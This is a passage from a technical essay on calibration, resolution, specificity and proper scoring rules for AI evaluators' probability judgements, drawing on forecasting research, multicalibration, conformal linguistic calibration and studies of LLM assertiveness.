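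Forecasters deal with that problem by judgement. *two directions for research on forecasting and decision* describes the training that the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting research programme, gave its volunteers. The training materials covered calibration, base rates and updating on new information, and treated "base rate" and "reference class" as the same thing. Skilled forecasters in the project adjusted their probabilities for what was unusual about the case. An AI evaluator can do the same, and can look up more reference classes than a person has time for. If it reports which classes it used and how it weighed them, a reader who thinks the contractor matters more can change the weights.

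The set of questions matters again when someone checks the evaluator's record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a claim such as "it gets 85% of questions right" depends entirely on how hard the questions were, since anyone can score 100% on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Calibration can also depend on the mix of questions, though less obviously. For example, a fact checker might give 80% to many medical claims and to equally many political claims, when 70% of the medical claims and 90% of the political claims are true. Over the whole set, 80% are true, so the checker looks calibrated, but a hospital that uses it only for medical claims will find it overconfident.

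### Calibration within every group

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid asked what forecasters must believe about their calibration on subsets of their forecasts if their beliefs obey the laws of probability. His forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, sees whether it rains, and takes that into account the next day. Someone then selects some of the days by a rule that uses only what was known before each outcome, such as "days that follow a dry day". Dawid proved that the forecaster must give probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days shrinking to zero as the number of selected days grows.

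The theorem is about the forecaster's beliefs, so it guarantees nothing about the weather itself. A forecaster with an absurd theory of rain must be just as sure of being calibrated as one with a good theory. Dawid thought this undermined the idea that rationality requires only consistent beliefs, because a sensible person would allow that they might be badly calibrated.

The theorem's conditions also matter for AI evaluators. The selection rule can't use hindsight, because a critic who picks out the forecasts that went wrong will always find miscalibration. The forecaster must also learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose an AI evaluator estimates the probability that each of 100 firms will fail next year, before learning any of the outcomes. It gives a recession a 50% chance, and thinks each firm has a 60% chance of failing in a recession and a 10% chance otherwise. It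 should give every firm 35%. But it expects about 60 firms to fail in a recession and about 10 otherwise, so it can expect its record to look miscalibrated either way, even though its beliefs are consistent.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, turned calibration within groups into a requirement that a developer can check and enforce. The developer lists groups, which may overlap. The evaluator is multicalibrated if, within each group and for each probability it gives, the share of true claims is close to that probability. The researchers were concerned with fairness, because a risk score can be accurate for a population as a whole but consistently too high for a minority within it. For a fact checker, the groups could be, for example, medical claims, claims about living people and claims that contain numbers.

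To achieve this, the developer finds a group and a stated probability where the gap is too large, shifts those forecasts to close the gap, and searches again. Since the groups overlap, one correction can create a new gap elsewhere, but the process must end. Correcting a gap of size g that affects a share w of the questions lowers the Brier score by wg². If the developer corrects only gaps of at least 0.1 that affect at least 5% of the questions, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.0005. An evaluator that starts with a score of 0.25 therefore needs at most 500 corrections, because the score cannot fall below zero.

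This requirement also produces resolution if the groups are well chosen. In the example with two kinds of question, the constant 0.5 is calibrated over the whole set but not within either kind. To be calibrated within both, an evaluator must give 0.9 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, which raises its resolution from 0 to 0.16. This only works if the evaluator can tell which group a question belongs to.

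Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They formed groups by clustering similar requests and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each request. Their confidence scores were better calibrated and more accurate than those from existing methods on several sets of questions.

The number of settled questions limits how many groups anyone can check. As Bosse and colleagues note, each question gives only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time or only 60%. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 170 questions. Checking twenty separate groups would take about 3,400 questions for that one stated probability. A developer therefore has to decide which groups matter most, which is a more manageable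 form of the reference class problem.

### Assumptions

Whether the tram line is worth its cost depends partly on how much the council values benefits that arrive decades from now. Economists express this as a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. An AI evaluator might give the benefits a 90% chance of exceeding the cost at a 2% rate and a 20% chance at a 6% rate. If it treats the two rates as equally plausible, its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%.

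A council that has already settled on a rate should use the 90% or the 20%, depending on the rate, rather than the 55%. The choice of rate is also partly moral, since it determines how much the interests of future residents count. Some people doubt that a moral view can have a probability, so they can't make sense of the 55%, but they can still use the two conditional numbers. An evaluator that reports only the 55% makes a moral choice for the council without disclosing it.

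Conditional probabilities mislead readers when the condition isn't stated. A traffic model may give a 99% chance of more than a million passengers, but that figure covers only the uncertainty inside the model. If there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, and the chance of exceeding a million is then 50%, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. A user who reads the 99% as the overall probability will underestimate the risk of falling short by a factor of about six.

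"If" can also mean either that a condition is observed or that someone brings it about. Lines built with a second tunnelling machine may rarely open on time, because managers order one only when a project is in serious trouble. The chance of an on-time opening given an order could then be low, even though ordering the machine would raise this line's chance. A council deciding whether to buy the machine needs to know how the purchase would change that chance.

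Testing a conditional forecast requires cases in which the condition held. Some councils do cut their budgets, so this is possible for "if the council cuts the budget", but no later event will confirm "if future people matter as much as present ones". However, someone evaluating a tram line can fix the discount rate and the value of an hour of travel time in advance, which leaves a question about passengers and travel times. That question is still hard because it requires estimating what would have happened without the line, but two people with different moral views can work on it together.

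### Whose verdict counts

"Will the tram line prove worth its cost?" can mean at least three things: whether the line will in fact be worth its cost, whether a panel of transport economists will conclude that it is, or whether the evaluator itself would conclude that after much more research. An evaluator should give these different probabilities, even if its beliefs never change.

Suppose the evaluator gives the line a 60% chance of being worth its cost. It expects the panel to approve 90% of worthwhile lines and 30% of wasteful ones. The panel then has a 66% chance of approving the line (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). If the evaluator keeps answering 60% and the panel settles many such questions, the evaluator will appear underconfident even if its beliefs about the lines are accurate. Whoever asks the question should therefore specify beforehand whose verdict counts.

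A panel's errors also limit resolution. In this example, even an evaluator that knew which lines were worthwhile could only forecast a 90% chance of approval for those and a 30% chance for the rest. By the law of total variance, this knowledge accounts for only 39% of the variance in the panel's verdicts. An evaluator that also studied the panel members' habits might do better without knowing anything more about trams. High resolution against a panel therefore partly measures skill at predicting the panel.

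The evaluator's own later opinion is a practical standard because it can be available within hours, by letting the system do more research and asking it again. But an evaluator that is certain of every answer, and equally certain after the research, meets this standard perfectly even if its answers are wrong. Agreement with the later opinion is evidence of accuracy only if there is some reason to trust that opinion, such as a good record on questions with known answers. Making panels and later opinions trustworthy enough for this purpose is a separate problem, which matters most for questions that are never clearly settled.

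### How much a best estimate may still change

Two evaluators can give the same probability but differ greatly in how much they expect it to change. One gives a 75% chance that a spinner will stop on red, because three quarters of it is red. Nothing it could learn before the spin is likely to change that estimate. The other gives a 75% chance that a tunnel wall is sound, but an inspection next week will move its estimate close to 0% or 100%. Both numbers are best estimates, but only the first is resilient, meaning that new evidence is unlikely to change it much.

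Being 75% sure of something is also different from being 75% sure that one will become 99% sure of it. Today's estimate must equal the average of one's possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Otherwise one could predict the direction of the change and should already have made it. If the evaluator is 75% sure today that the wall is sound and gives a 75% chance that the inspection will raise this to 99%, then its estimate must fall to 3% in the other 25% of cases, because 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.75.

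The law of total variance gives a measure of resilience for this single question. The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, and the variance of the future estimate, which will be 99% or 3%, is 0.173. The inspection should therefore remove about 92% of the uncertainty. For the spinner, the figure is zero. Both estimates have the same expected Brier score today, so a record of past scores can't show which of an evaluator's numbers are resilient.

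The difference matters to anyone who can wait. The council has good reason to delay a decision about the tunnel by a week, but no reason to delay a bet on the spinner. The difference also matters for plans that require near certainty. Suppose a safety authority will license the tunnel only if its engineers are 99% sure that the wall is sound. The contractor has a fair prospect of a licence if the engineers have a 75% chance of becoming 99% sure, but none if they have an 80% chance of becoming only 90% sure and no further tests are available.

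Because today's estimate should equal the expected later one, a developer can also test an AI evaluator on questions whose answers aren't settled. The developer records the evaluator's probabilities on several hundred questions, lets it do more research, and records them again. Individual estimates should move, but the average change should be close to zero. If the estimates rise by five points on average, the first ones were too low, judged by the later ones. The stubborn evaluator also passes this test, so a pass alone isn't evidence of accuracy.

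### The wording of the question and of the answer

When a question is ambiguous, the probability someone gives depends partly on how they read it. Astral Codex Ten compared answers to a question that won't settle until 2040. An AI system from the company FutureSearch gave 7%, and one from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human forecaster with a strong record said 5 to 10%, depending on an ambiguity in the wording. The two systems differed by less than the human's answers under the two readings, and they may have read the question differently. Gooen proposed in December 2025 to explore and reduce the variation in language models' judgements by sampling many of them. If the answers vary with the phrasing, their spread gives some idea of how much the wording matters, but an average over several readings may not be the right answer under any one of them.

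The wording of the answer matters because many users never see a probability and judge the system's certainty from its prose. People attach different numbers to phrases such as "it is possible that". Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's prose reflects how certain the model is. They had GPT-4 judge 12,800 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, explain each verdict and give an uncertainty score. They then recalibrated the scores on separate data. Their "internal certainty" is therefore a corrected version of a number the model wrote, not a direct measurement of what happens inside the network. The corrected scores closely matched the observed frequencies.

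To measure how assertive the explanations were, they had 14 people rate 800 texts from 0 to 10, where 10 meant decisive language that left no room for doubt. They then trained several models to predict the ratings. The best at the time, a version of GPT-4o, had less than half the squared error of earlier methods. A smaller model, which anyone can download, did better in later tests.

The certainty scores varied widely, while most explanations were moderately assertive. The rank correlation between certainty and assertiveness was 0.3, where 1 would mean that more certain verdicts always came with more assertive explanations and 0 would mean no relationship.

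In a follow-up survey, 467 Americans each rated the assertiveness of four explanations. GPT-4o had rewritten each original explanation in a more assertive and a less assertive version, so the survey covered three versions of every text. These were the rank correlations:

| Comparison | All versions | Original versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Model's assertiveness rating and people's rating | 0.59 | 0.40 |
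| Certainty and model's assertiveness rating | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Certainty and people's assertiveness rating | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The first row shows that the automatic ratings capture much of what readers perceive. The other two suggest that readers can learn very little about GPT-4's certainty from its tone. The figures for all versions overstate the problem, because the rewriting changed the tone but not the certainty score, which would weaken the correlation even for a model whose own prose matched its certainty perfectly. The original versions are a fairer test, but their correlations with certainty are weak too, and could be due to chance.

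Ghafouri and colleagues describe the certainty score in one place as the model's confidence in its own verdict, and in another as the probability that the statement is true. A score near 0 means deep uncertainty on the first scale, but on the second it means the model is almost sure the statement is false. One of their examples of a mismatch has a certainty of 0.03 and fairly assertive prose. The claim is that insured Floridians pay about $2,000 per hospital stay to cover the uninsured, and the explanation concludes that this oversimplifies the matter. That score fits a confident "false" at least as well as it fits deep uncertainty. If the correlations were calculated on the probability scale unchanged, firm and well-founded denials were counted as mismatches, and the true relationship may be stronger than the reported one.

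They also acknowledge that a correlation shows only whether tone and certainty rise and fall together, so a model could have a perfect correlation and still sound too sure of everything. The study also tested the prose of only one model, now several generations old, on one kind of claim. But they cite other work from the same period that suggests the same thing. Yona and colleagues (2024) found that language models often answer decisively when they are internally uncertain, and that instructions in the prompt aren't enough to correct this.

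## How specific an answer should be

An evaluator can also express doubt by making its answer vaguer. Suppose someone asks when a little-known painter was born, and the evaluator considers 1642 the most likely year. It could give any of these answers:

| Answer | Probability that it is true | Birth years it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1642 | 25% | 1 |
| The 1640s | 70% | 10 |
| The seventeenth century | 97% | 100 |
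| "I don't know" | 100% | All |

Each answer includes the one above it, so its probability is at least as high. Calibration doesn't determine which answer to give, because all four probabilities can be calibrated. The evaluator has to weigh how informative an answer is against how likely it is to be right.

### How people make the choice

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) ran three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the comparisons. People saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". The researchers told them the right answer was 159, yet 90% preferred the first estimate, although only the second included that number.

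Their explanation is that people add up how informative an interval is and how large its error is for its stated precision. They measure the error as the distance from the middle of the interval to the truth, divided by the interval's width. If the truth is 159, an estimate of "120 to 140" is off by about 1.5 widths and "130 to 132" is off by 14. The midpoints are about equally far from the truth, but the second interval is a tenth as wide.

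The 1997 paper also tested how people produce estimates. In one experiment, 44 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions as if a friend had asked them, and chose how coarse a scale to use for each one, for example years, decades or centuries. They would have been right 5% of the time if they had used the finest scale for every question, and 67% of the time if they had used the second-coarsest. When they chose the scale themselves, they were right between 37% and 56% of the time on every scale except the coarsest, which covered the whole range and so couldn't be wrong. The students gave coarser answers when they knew less, which kept their error roughly in proportion to the width of the answer.

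Another group had to give intervals that they were 95% sure contained the truth. Only 43% of the intervals did, and they weren't significantly wider than those of the students who answered as if to a friend. The median person would have had to make their intervals 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time. The lowest factor for anyone in the group was 5, which would turn "200 to 260 million" for the US population into "80 to 380 million". A factor of 17 would put the lower end below zero.

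Psychologists usually call this overconfidence. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post that the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern helped write, defends it as a sensible trade of accuracy for information. For example, someone who expects to arrive for dinner at about 5:30 doesn't say "between 5 and 8". A reader of the post objected that people may well use 50% intervals in daily life, but should widen them when someone asks for 90%. The objection seems right for AI evaluators. An evaluator can give a narrow interval without misstating its confidence by calling it a 50% interval.

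People who pay for forecasts may also have different preferences from students judging trivia. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, measured how much users would pay for price forecasts with different properties. Coverage, meaning how often the intervals contained the actual price, mattered more to users than the width of the intervals or the size of the error relative to the width.

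### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters of quantities should make their forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. A narrow interval is an advantage only if intervals of that kind contain the truth as often as the forecaster claims.

They illustrate this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a part that nobody could, and both parts varied equally. The ideal forecaster used the knowable part. A second forecaster ignored it and gave the same forecast every time, based on the long-run spread of outcomes. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the truth 90.0% of the time and the second's 90.7%, so checking coverage can't distinguish them. But the ideal forecaster's intervals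 had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the second's, so the rule selects the ideal forecaster.

Two more forecasters gave distorted forecasts whose errors cancelled over the whole series. They also passed the coverage check, with average widths of about 3.6 and 3.7. Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts*, replied that parts of the example are unrealistic. But the comparison with the second forecaster is realistic enough, because weather and economic forecasters often use long-run records as a benchmark.

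The rule works only as well as the check of calibration. A forecaster could predict each day's temperature by drawing one exact value at random from past records. Over a year, these forecasts would have the same overall distribution as the real temperatures, which is one form of calibration, and they would be as sharp as a forecast can be, but they would be worthless. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals, can also mislead. Gneiting and colleagues construct a forecaster whose intervals are too narrow on volatile days and too wide on calm ones. The errors cancel, so coverage is right at every level, yet the forecasts are sharper on average than the ideal forecaster's. Checking calibration separately on volatile and calm days would expose the problem.

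### Scoring an interval

The rule doesn't say how to compare a forecaster who is slightly miscalibrated but sharp with one who is calibrated but vague. A proper score combines the two in one number. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the one for intervals. Let α be the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval, half of it on each side, so α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. If the interval runs from l to u, then

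interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. A forecaster receives one point for each unit of the interval's width and, for a 90% interval, 20 points for each unit by which the truth falls outside it.

Suppose an evaluator's belief about a quantity is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. It has to give a 90% interval and considers three widths:

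| Interval around the best estimate | Width | Chance that it contains the truth | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 20 | 68% | 33 | 53 |
| ±16.4 | 33 | 90% | 8 | 41 |
| ±30 | 60 | 99.7% | 0.2 | 60 |

The honest 90% interval has the best expected score. Suppose the evaluator moves the upper end outward by one unit. This always loses one point, but it gains about 20 points if the truth lies above the interval, so it improves the expected score when the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. At +10 the chance is 16%, so the move gains about three points on average and loses one. At +30 the chance is about 0.1%, so the evaluator would do better to move the end inward. The expected gain and the loss balance when 5% of the probability lies above the interval. The same reasoning puts 5% below the lower end, which gives the honest 90% interval.

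Better information lowers the score further. If the evaluator learned enough to halve its standard deviation, its honest interval would be half as wide and its expected score would fall from 41 to about 21.

The score also helps explain the preference for "140 to 150" over "50 to 300". If both are 90% intervals, the narrow one scores 10 for its width plus 20 × 9 for missing 159 by 9, a total of 190. The wide one scores 250, so the narrow one is better, in line with the preference. If both are 95% intervals, each unit of error adds 40 instead of 20, so the narrow one scores 370 and the wide one is better. The more certainty a forecaster claims for a narrow answer, the less error it can have and still score better than a wide one.

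A forecaster can give several intervals for the same quantity. In the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research groups, each team gave a median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. The weighted interval score combines the scores of all of them, and *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. Unlike the log score, it depends on how far the forecast was from the truth. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed, where the true figure was 190. One had a mean of 60, and the other had a mean of 80 and was narrower. The first got a slightly better log score because its wider spread made 190 a little less improbable. The second got a better weighted interval score, 88 against 104 (lower is better), because it was nearer the truth. A hospital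 that planned for the pessimistic case in the second forecast would have had 128 beds ready, compared with 118 under the first.

Bracher and colleagues say the widths represent sharpness and the penalties represent calibration. This split differs from Murphy's. The honest forecaster in the table is perfectly calibrated but still expects a penalty of 8, because one in ten 90% intervals should miss.

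### Making a language model's answer less specific

Many answers are given in words rather than as numbers or intervals. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a system that makes a language model's answer in words less specific until it is reliable enough. The system represents a claim as the set of situations in which it would be true, so a vaguer claim is a larger set. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the largest US city leans towards Los Angeles. It could say "possibly Los Angeles", give Los Angeles 60%, or decline to answer. The system would have it say "a coastal city", which is less precise but true.

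The system works in five steps:

1. It asks the model the same question 100 times.
2. A second language model groups the answers that mean the same thing, such as "New York" and "NYC", and the system counts the answers in each group.
3. The system starts with the largest group and adds others one after another, which produces a series of larger and larger sets. It adds the groups closest in meaning first, even if others are more common. If the main answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, because nobody could easily describe "2020 or 2016, but not 2019" in a natural phrase.
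4. For each set, a language model writes one claim that fits every answer inside the set and none outside it. The instructions present the answers as the beliefs of someone who may be mistaken. Without this, the model tended to ignore answers that it knew were false.
5. The system decides how large the set has to be. It tries different thresholds, such as 40 or 60 of the 100 sampled answers, on questions with known answers, and measures how often the resulting claims are right. A statistical test then selects a threshold at which the error rate is very probably below the limit that the user has set.

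The last step is necessary because a model can give the same wrong answer 90 times out of 100. Agreement among its answers measures the model's consistency, and only questions with known answers can show how often a given level of agreement goes with the truth. Conformal methods use such questions to find how large a set of answers must be to contain the truth at a chosen rate. The guarantee holds on average for questions like those used for the calibration, so, like overall calibration, it can fail for a particular topic.

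Jiang and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on two question sets, SimpleQA and Natural Questions. SimpleQA contains short factual questions selected because they were hard for GPT-4, and GPT-4o answered only 38.2% correctly. Natural Questions comes from real Google searches. An answer counted as right if it was relevant and consistent with the known answer, however general it was.

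On both sets, accuracy rose steadily as the answers became vaguer, and stayed close to the level the calibration guaranteed. On SimpleQA, the small model's accuracy eventually exceeded GPT-4o's. One question asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born. "Kyiv" was wrong, and so was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", but the next answer, which dropped "central or eastern", was right.

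The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't show that the small model knew more, because the small model gave vaguer answers and GPT-4o could have done the same. Even the method's vaguest answers on SimpleQA were right only about half the time. A claim that covers all 100 sampled answers is still false if none of them is correct.

The researchers measured the information in each claim by estimating how surprising it would be to someone who knew only the question. This measure fell gradually as the answers became vaguer. When the researchers simply told the model to rewrite its answer until it was confident enough, the answers quickly became uninformative. One author also checked by hand, on 53 questions, whether the vaguer claims described the right sets of answers. About 81% of the answers that the author matched to the claims belonged to the intended sets, and the author found 91% of the answers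 in those sets. The check excluded two other questions because it was unclear exactly whom a phrase like "a famous chemist" covers.

Sampling 100 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on 3,770 of the rewritten claims to do the rewriting directly. On claims from biographies, the trained model was better than the original at following instructions about how certain a claim should be, and its claims were more often true.

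### "I don't know" as the least specific answer

Jiang and colleagues point out that "I don't know" is equivalent to naming the set of all possible answers, so it can't be false but rules nothing out. Abstention therefore comes after the year, the decade and the century on the same scale, as the least specific answer, and an evaluator can decide whether to abstain the same way it chooses among the others.

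Suppose the right year is worth 10 to a user of the painter's biography, the right decade 6 and the right century 1. The best answer then depends on how much an error costs:

| Answer | Expected value if an error costs 5 | If it costs 30 | If it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1642 | −1.3 | −20 | −35 |
| The 1640s | 2.7 | −4.8 | −10.8 |
| The seventeenth century | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

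The evaluator should give the decade to a curious visitor, the century to someone about to print a catalogue, and no answer to someone for whom an error would be disastrous, even though its beliefs are the same in all three cases. A test that gives "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer has no penalty for error, so guessing always has a higher expected mark than abstaining.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied how people decide how specific to be. In their model, people want an answer to be informative enough, and they want to be confident enough in it. People with moderate knowledge can usually find a level of detail that meets both aims, but people who know little can't, because any answer vague enough for them to be confident in is too vague to be worth giving. These people often gave answers they weren't confident in, even though they could make them as vague as they liked.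 Some answered "don't know" instead when they had that option.

Jiang and colleagues compared vaguer answers with abstention, in which the model declined a question if too few of its 100 sampled answers agreed. Vaguer answers did much better on SimpleQA, where the model was seldom confident enough to answer. On Natural Questions, abstention didn't improve accuracy steadily. The comparison is a little loose because it matches the share of questions declined with the share of sampled answers that the vaguer claim covered. Whether a vague answer to every question is better than a precise answer to half of them depends on what the user needs. "A city in Ukraine" may help someone planning archival research, but it's useless to someone filling in a form.

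An evaluator that is unsure of a date can name the decade or century, but the only vaguer answer to a yes-or-no question is one like "it will open on time or it won't", which gives no information. The evaluator can express its uncertainty as a probability instead. If it knows nothing special about a tram line, it can give the base rate for such lines, which is more useful than "I don't know" and is not the same as answering 50%. This suggests a fair way to score evaluators that skip questions. Answering only the easy ones raises an evaluator's average score, so a tester can enter the base rate for every question it skipped and score the whole set.

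### How precise a probability should be

A probability can be more or less specific. An evaluator might say "likely", "about 70%" or "71.3%", and the last may seem too exact for a judgement about politics or tram lines.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament to categories that match common phrases, including those recommended to US intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. They recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions of uncertainty. They cite the Joint Chiefs of Staff's use of the word "fair" in assessing the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. In 1977, General Gray still regretted not insisting on figures, because he thought others had misunderstood the word.

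If the calibrated probability is p and the evaluator states q, the evaluator's expected Brier score is worse by (p − q)². Suppose calibrated forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and someone divides the range into k equal categories and replaces each forecast with the midpoint of its category. This loses 1/k² of the resolution. Three categories lose 11%, seven lose 2%, and ten lose 1%. Rounding to the nearest percentage point loses almost none.

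Rounding does more harm near 0 and 100% than in the middle of the scale. If an evaluator rounds a well-founded 0.1% to 5%, its expected Brier score gets worse by 0.0024, the same as if it had rounded 50% to 54.9%. But the first change multiplies the stated odds of the event by more than 50. The log score penalizes it more heavily, with an expected added loss of about 0.046, compared with 0.005 for the second. An evaluator that judges rare disasters therefore needs finer steps at the ends of the scale. It can get them by rounding the odds instead of the probability, for example so that each step doubles the odds. The steps then run from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%, and get smaller as they approach 100%.

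Extra digits can also be false precision. An evaluator might say 24.566% even though the answer is yes equally often for the questions it puts at 21% and those it puts at 29%. A tester can check for false precision by rounding the forecasts more and more coarsely until the score gets noticeably worse. With few questions the results are erratic, because rounding 75% up to 80% improves the score whenever the answer is yes. Very coarse rounding also moves every forecast to 50%, which makes an evaluator that is worse than chance look better.

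An alternative is to convert each probability to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, add random noise and measure how much noise it takes to damage the score. This gives smoother results, but they don't show whether the digits in a forecast are meaningful. The log penalties for a yes and for a no differ by exactly the log-odds, and noise that averages zero leaves the average log-odds unchanged. The noise therefore raises the expected penalty by the same amount whatever the outcomes were. That amount depends on how close the forecasts are to 0 or 100%, so two evaluators with the same forecasts get the same expected result even if only one evaluator's digits are meaningful.

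Rounding an evaluator's forecasts can show whether the second digit carries information, if there are enough questions. Rounding to ten equal categories makes a calibrated evaluator's Brier score worse by about 0.0008. If the digits within each category are random, rounding improves the score by the same amount. The tester would need roughly 3,000 independent questions for a difference that small to reach twice its standard error. Few have that many, so developers often can't tell whether the second digit means anything. Keeping it does little harm, as long as readers don't take it as a sign of careful research. Rounding can help an overconfident evaluator if it pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle, but recalibration does that more reliably.

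### When calibration and resolution conflict

An evaluator working from fixed information doesn't have to trade calibration for resolution if it honestly reports its full distribution. For a yes-or-no question, its honest probabilities are calibrated and have the highest resolution its information allows. Moving them towards 0 and 100% to look decisive makes them less calibrated without adding resolution. Moving them all to the base rate to look modest removes their resolution.

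If an evaluator gives a probability for each year in which a painter might have been born, a reader can add these up to get the probability for any decade or century. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose between answering "1642" and "the 1640s", and each reader can use whatever level of detail suits their purpose.

The evaluator faces this choice again when it has to give a single answer in plain words. Readers will probably take "The painter was born in 1642" as close to certain, although such an answer is true only 25% of the time. For its unqualified statements to be true at least 95% of the time, the evaluator has to give only the century. This makes the answer less specific, which is different from lowering resolution in the statistical sense, but the reader still loses information. Adding "25%" to the year would remove the conflict, as would a short list of the most likely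 years with their probabilities.

When few questions have been settled, improving resolution can worsen calibration. Suppose a developer has 20 past claims to which an evaluator gave similar probabilities, and half of them were true. The developer suspects that the ten claims with official sources are true more often than the ten without, and could correct the evaluator's probabilities for each kind separately. If the suspicion is right, this adds resolution. But each correction would depend on ten claims instead of 20, so it would be less accurate, and calibration on new claims would be worse. By a standard calculation, the split improves the expected Brier score only if the true frequencies of the two kinds differ by more than about 21 percentage points. With 500 past claims, a difference of 4 or 5 points is enough. A developer with little data may therefore do better with fewer groups,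 and can divide them further as more answers come in.

Rewards can also create a conflict, even for an evaluator that has plenty of data and can state any probability. A grader who accepts any answer consistent with the truth, without measuring how much it rules out, will give "the seventeenth century" a better mark than "the 1640s". A reader who can't check the answer will often prefer "1642". Yaniv and Foster note that listeners can appreciate an informative estimate immediately but learn only later whether it was accurate. If the question is never settled, they never learn this, and nothing corrects their preference for precise answers.

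## Scoring rules and the incentives they give forecasters

A proper score gives an evaluator its best expected result when it states what it believes, so a grader can use one to avoid rewarding vague or overconfident answers. Brier designed his score for this purpose, and a short calculation shows that it is proper.

### Why honesty has the best expected score

Suppose an evaluator believes that a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and it reports some probability q. Its loss on the Brier score is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. The expected loss is therefore

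0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

If an evaluator believes a claim is true with probability p and reports q, its expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The squared term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so p is the only best report and the Brier score is strictly proper. The second term comes from the evaluator's uncertainty about the claim, and no choice of q can reduce it. For a belief of 0.7, the best report is 0.7, and the expected loss is then 0.21.

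Absolute error, the plain distance between the report and the outcome, seems just as reasonable a penalty, but it isn't proper. With the same belief, the expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling as q rises:

| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
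| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the evaluator gets its best expected score by reporting 100% for every belief above 50% and 0% for every belief below 50%. A user would then see the same "100%" for a claim the evaluator thinks is 51% likely and one it thinks is 99% likely. The table also shows that the Brier score does little to discourage small misstatements, since reporting 80% when the evaluator believes 70% worsens the average score by only 0.01.

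### The general form of a proper score

Many other scores are proper, and one construction produces all of them. The construction is easier to follow when higher scores are better, so we use the negative of the Brier loss. Let G(p) be the expected score of an evaluator that believes the probability is p and reports it. For this version of the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve that is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and −0.25 at p = 0.5.

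Now fix a report q and vary the belief p. The expected score is p times the score for "true" plus (1 − p) times the score for "false", which is a straight line in p. The line meets the curve where p equals q. If the score is proper, the line can never rise above the curve, because then some belief would do better with a dishonest report. The line must therefore be a tangent, and the expected score of reporting q is

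G(q) + G′(q)(p − q)

where G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. At q = 0.7 the Brier curve has a height of −0.21 and a slope of 0.4. Following the tangent to p = 1 gives −0.09, the score for a true claim, and following it to p = 0 gives −0.49, the score for a false one.

The construction also works in reverse, so reading scores off the tangents of any curve that bends upward gives a proper score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, restate a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery that covers any finite number of outcomes. By this theorem, a score is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function G in this way, and strictly proper when G is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches.

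A forecaster who misstates a probability loses expected score equal to the gap between the curve and the tangent, so the loss depends on how sharply the curve bends. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere. The log score's curve, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), bends about 25 times as sharply at 1% as at 50%.

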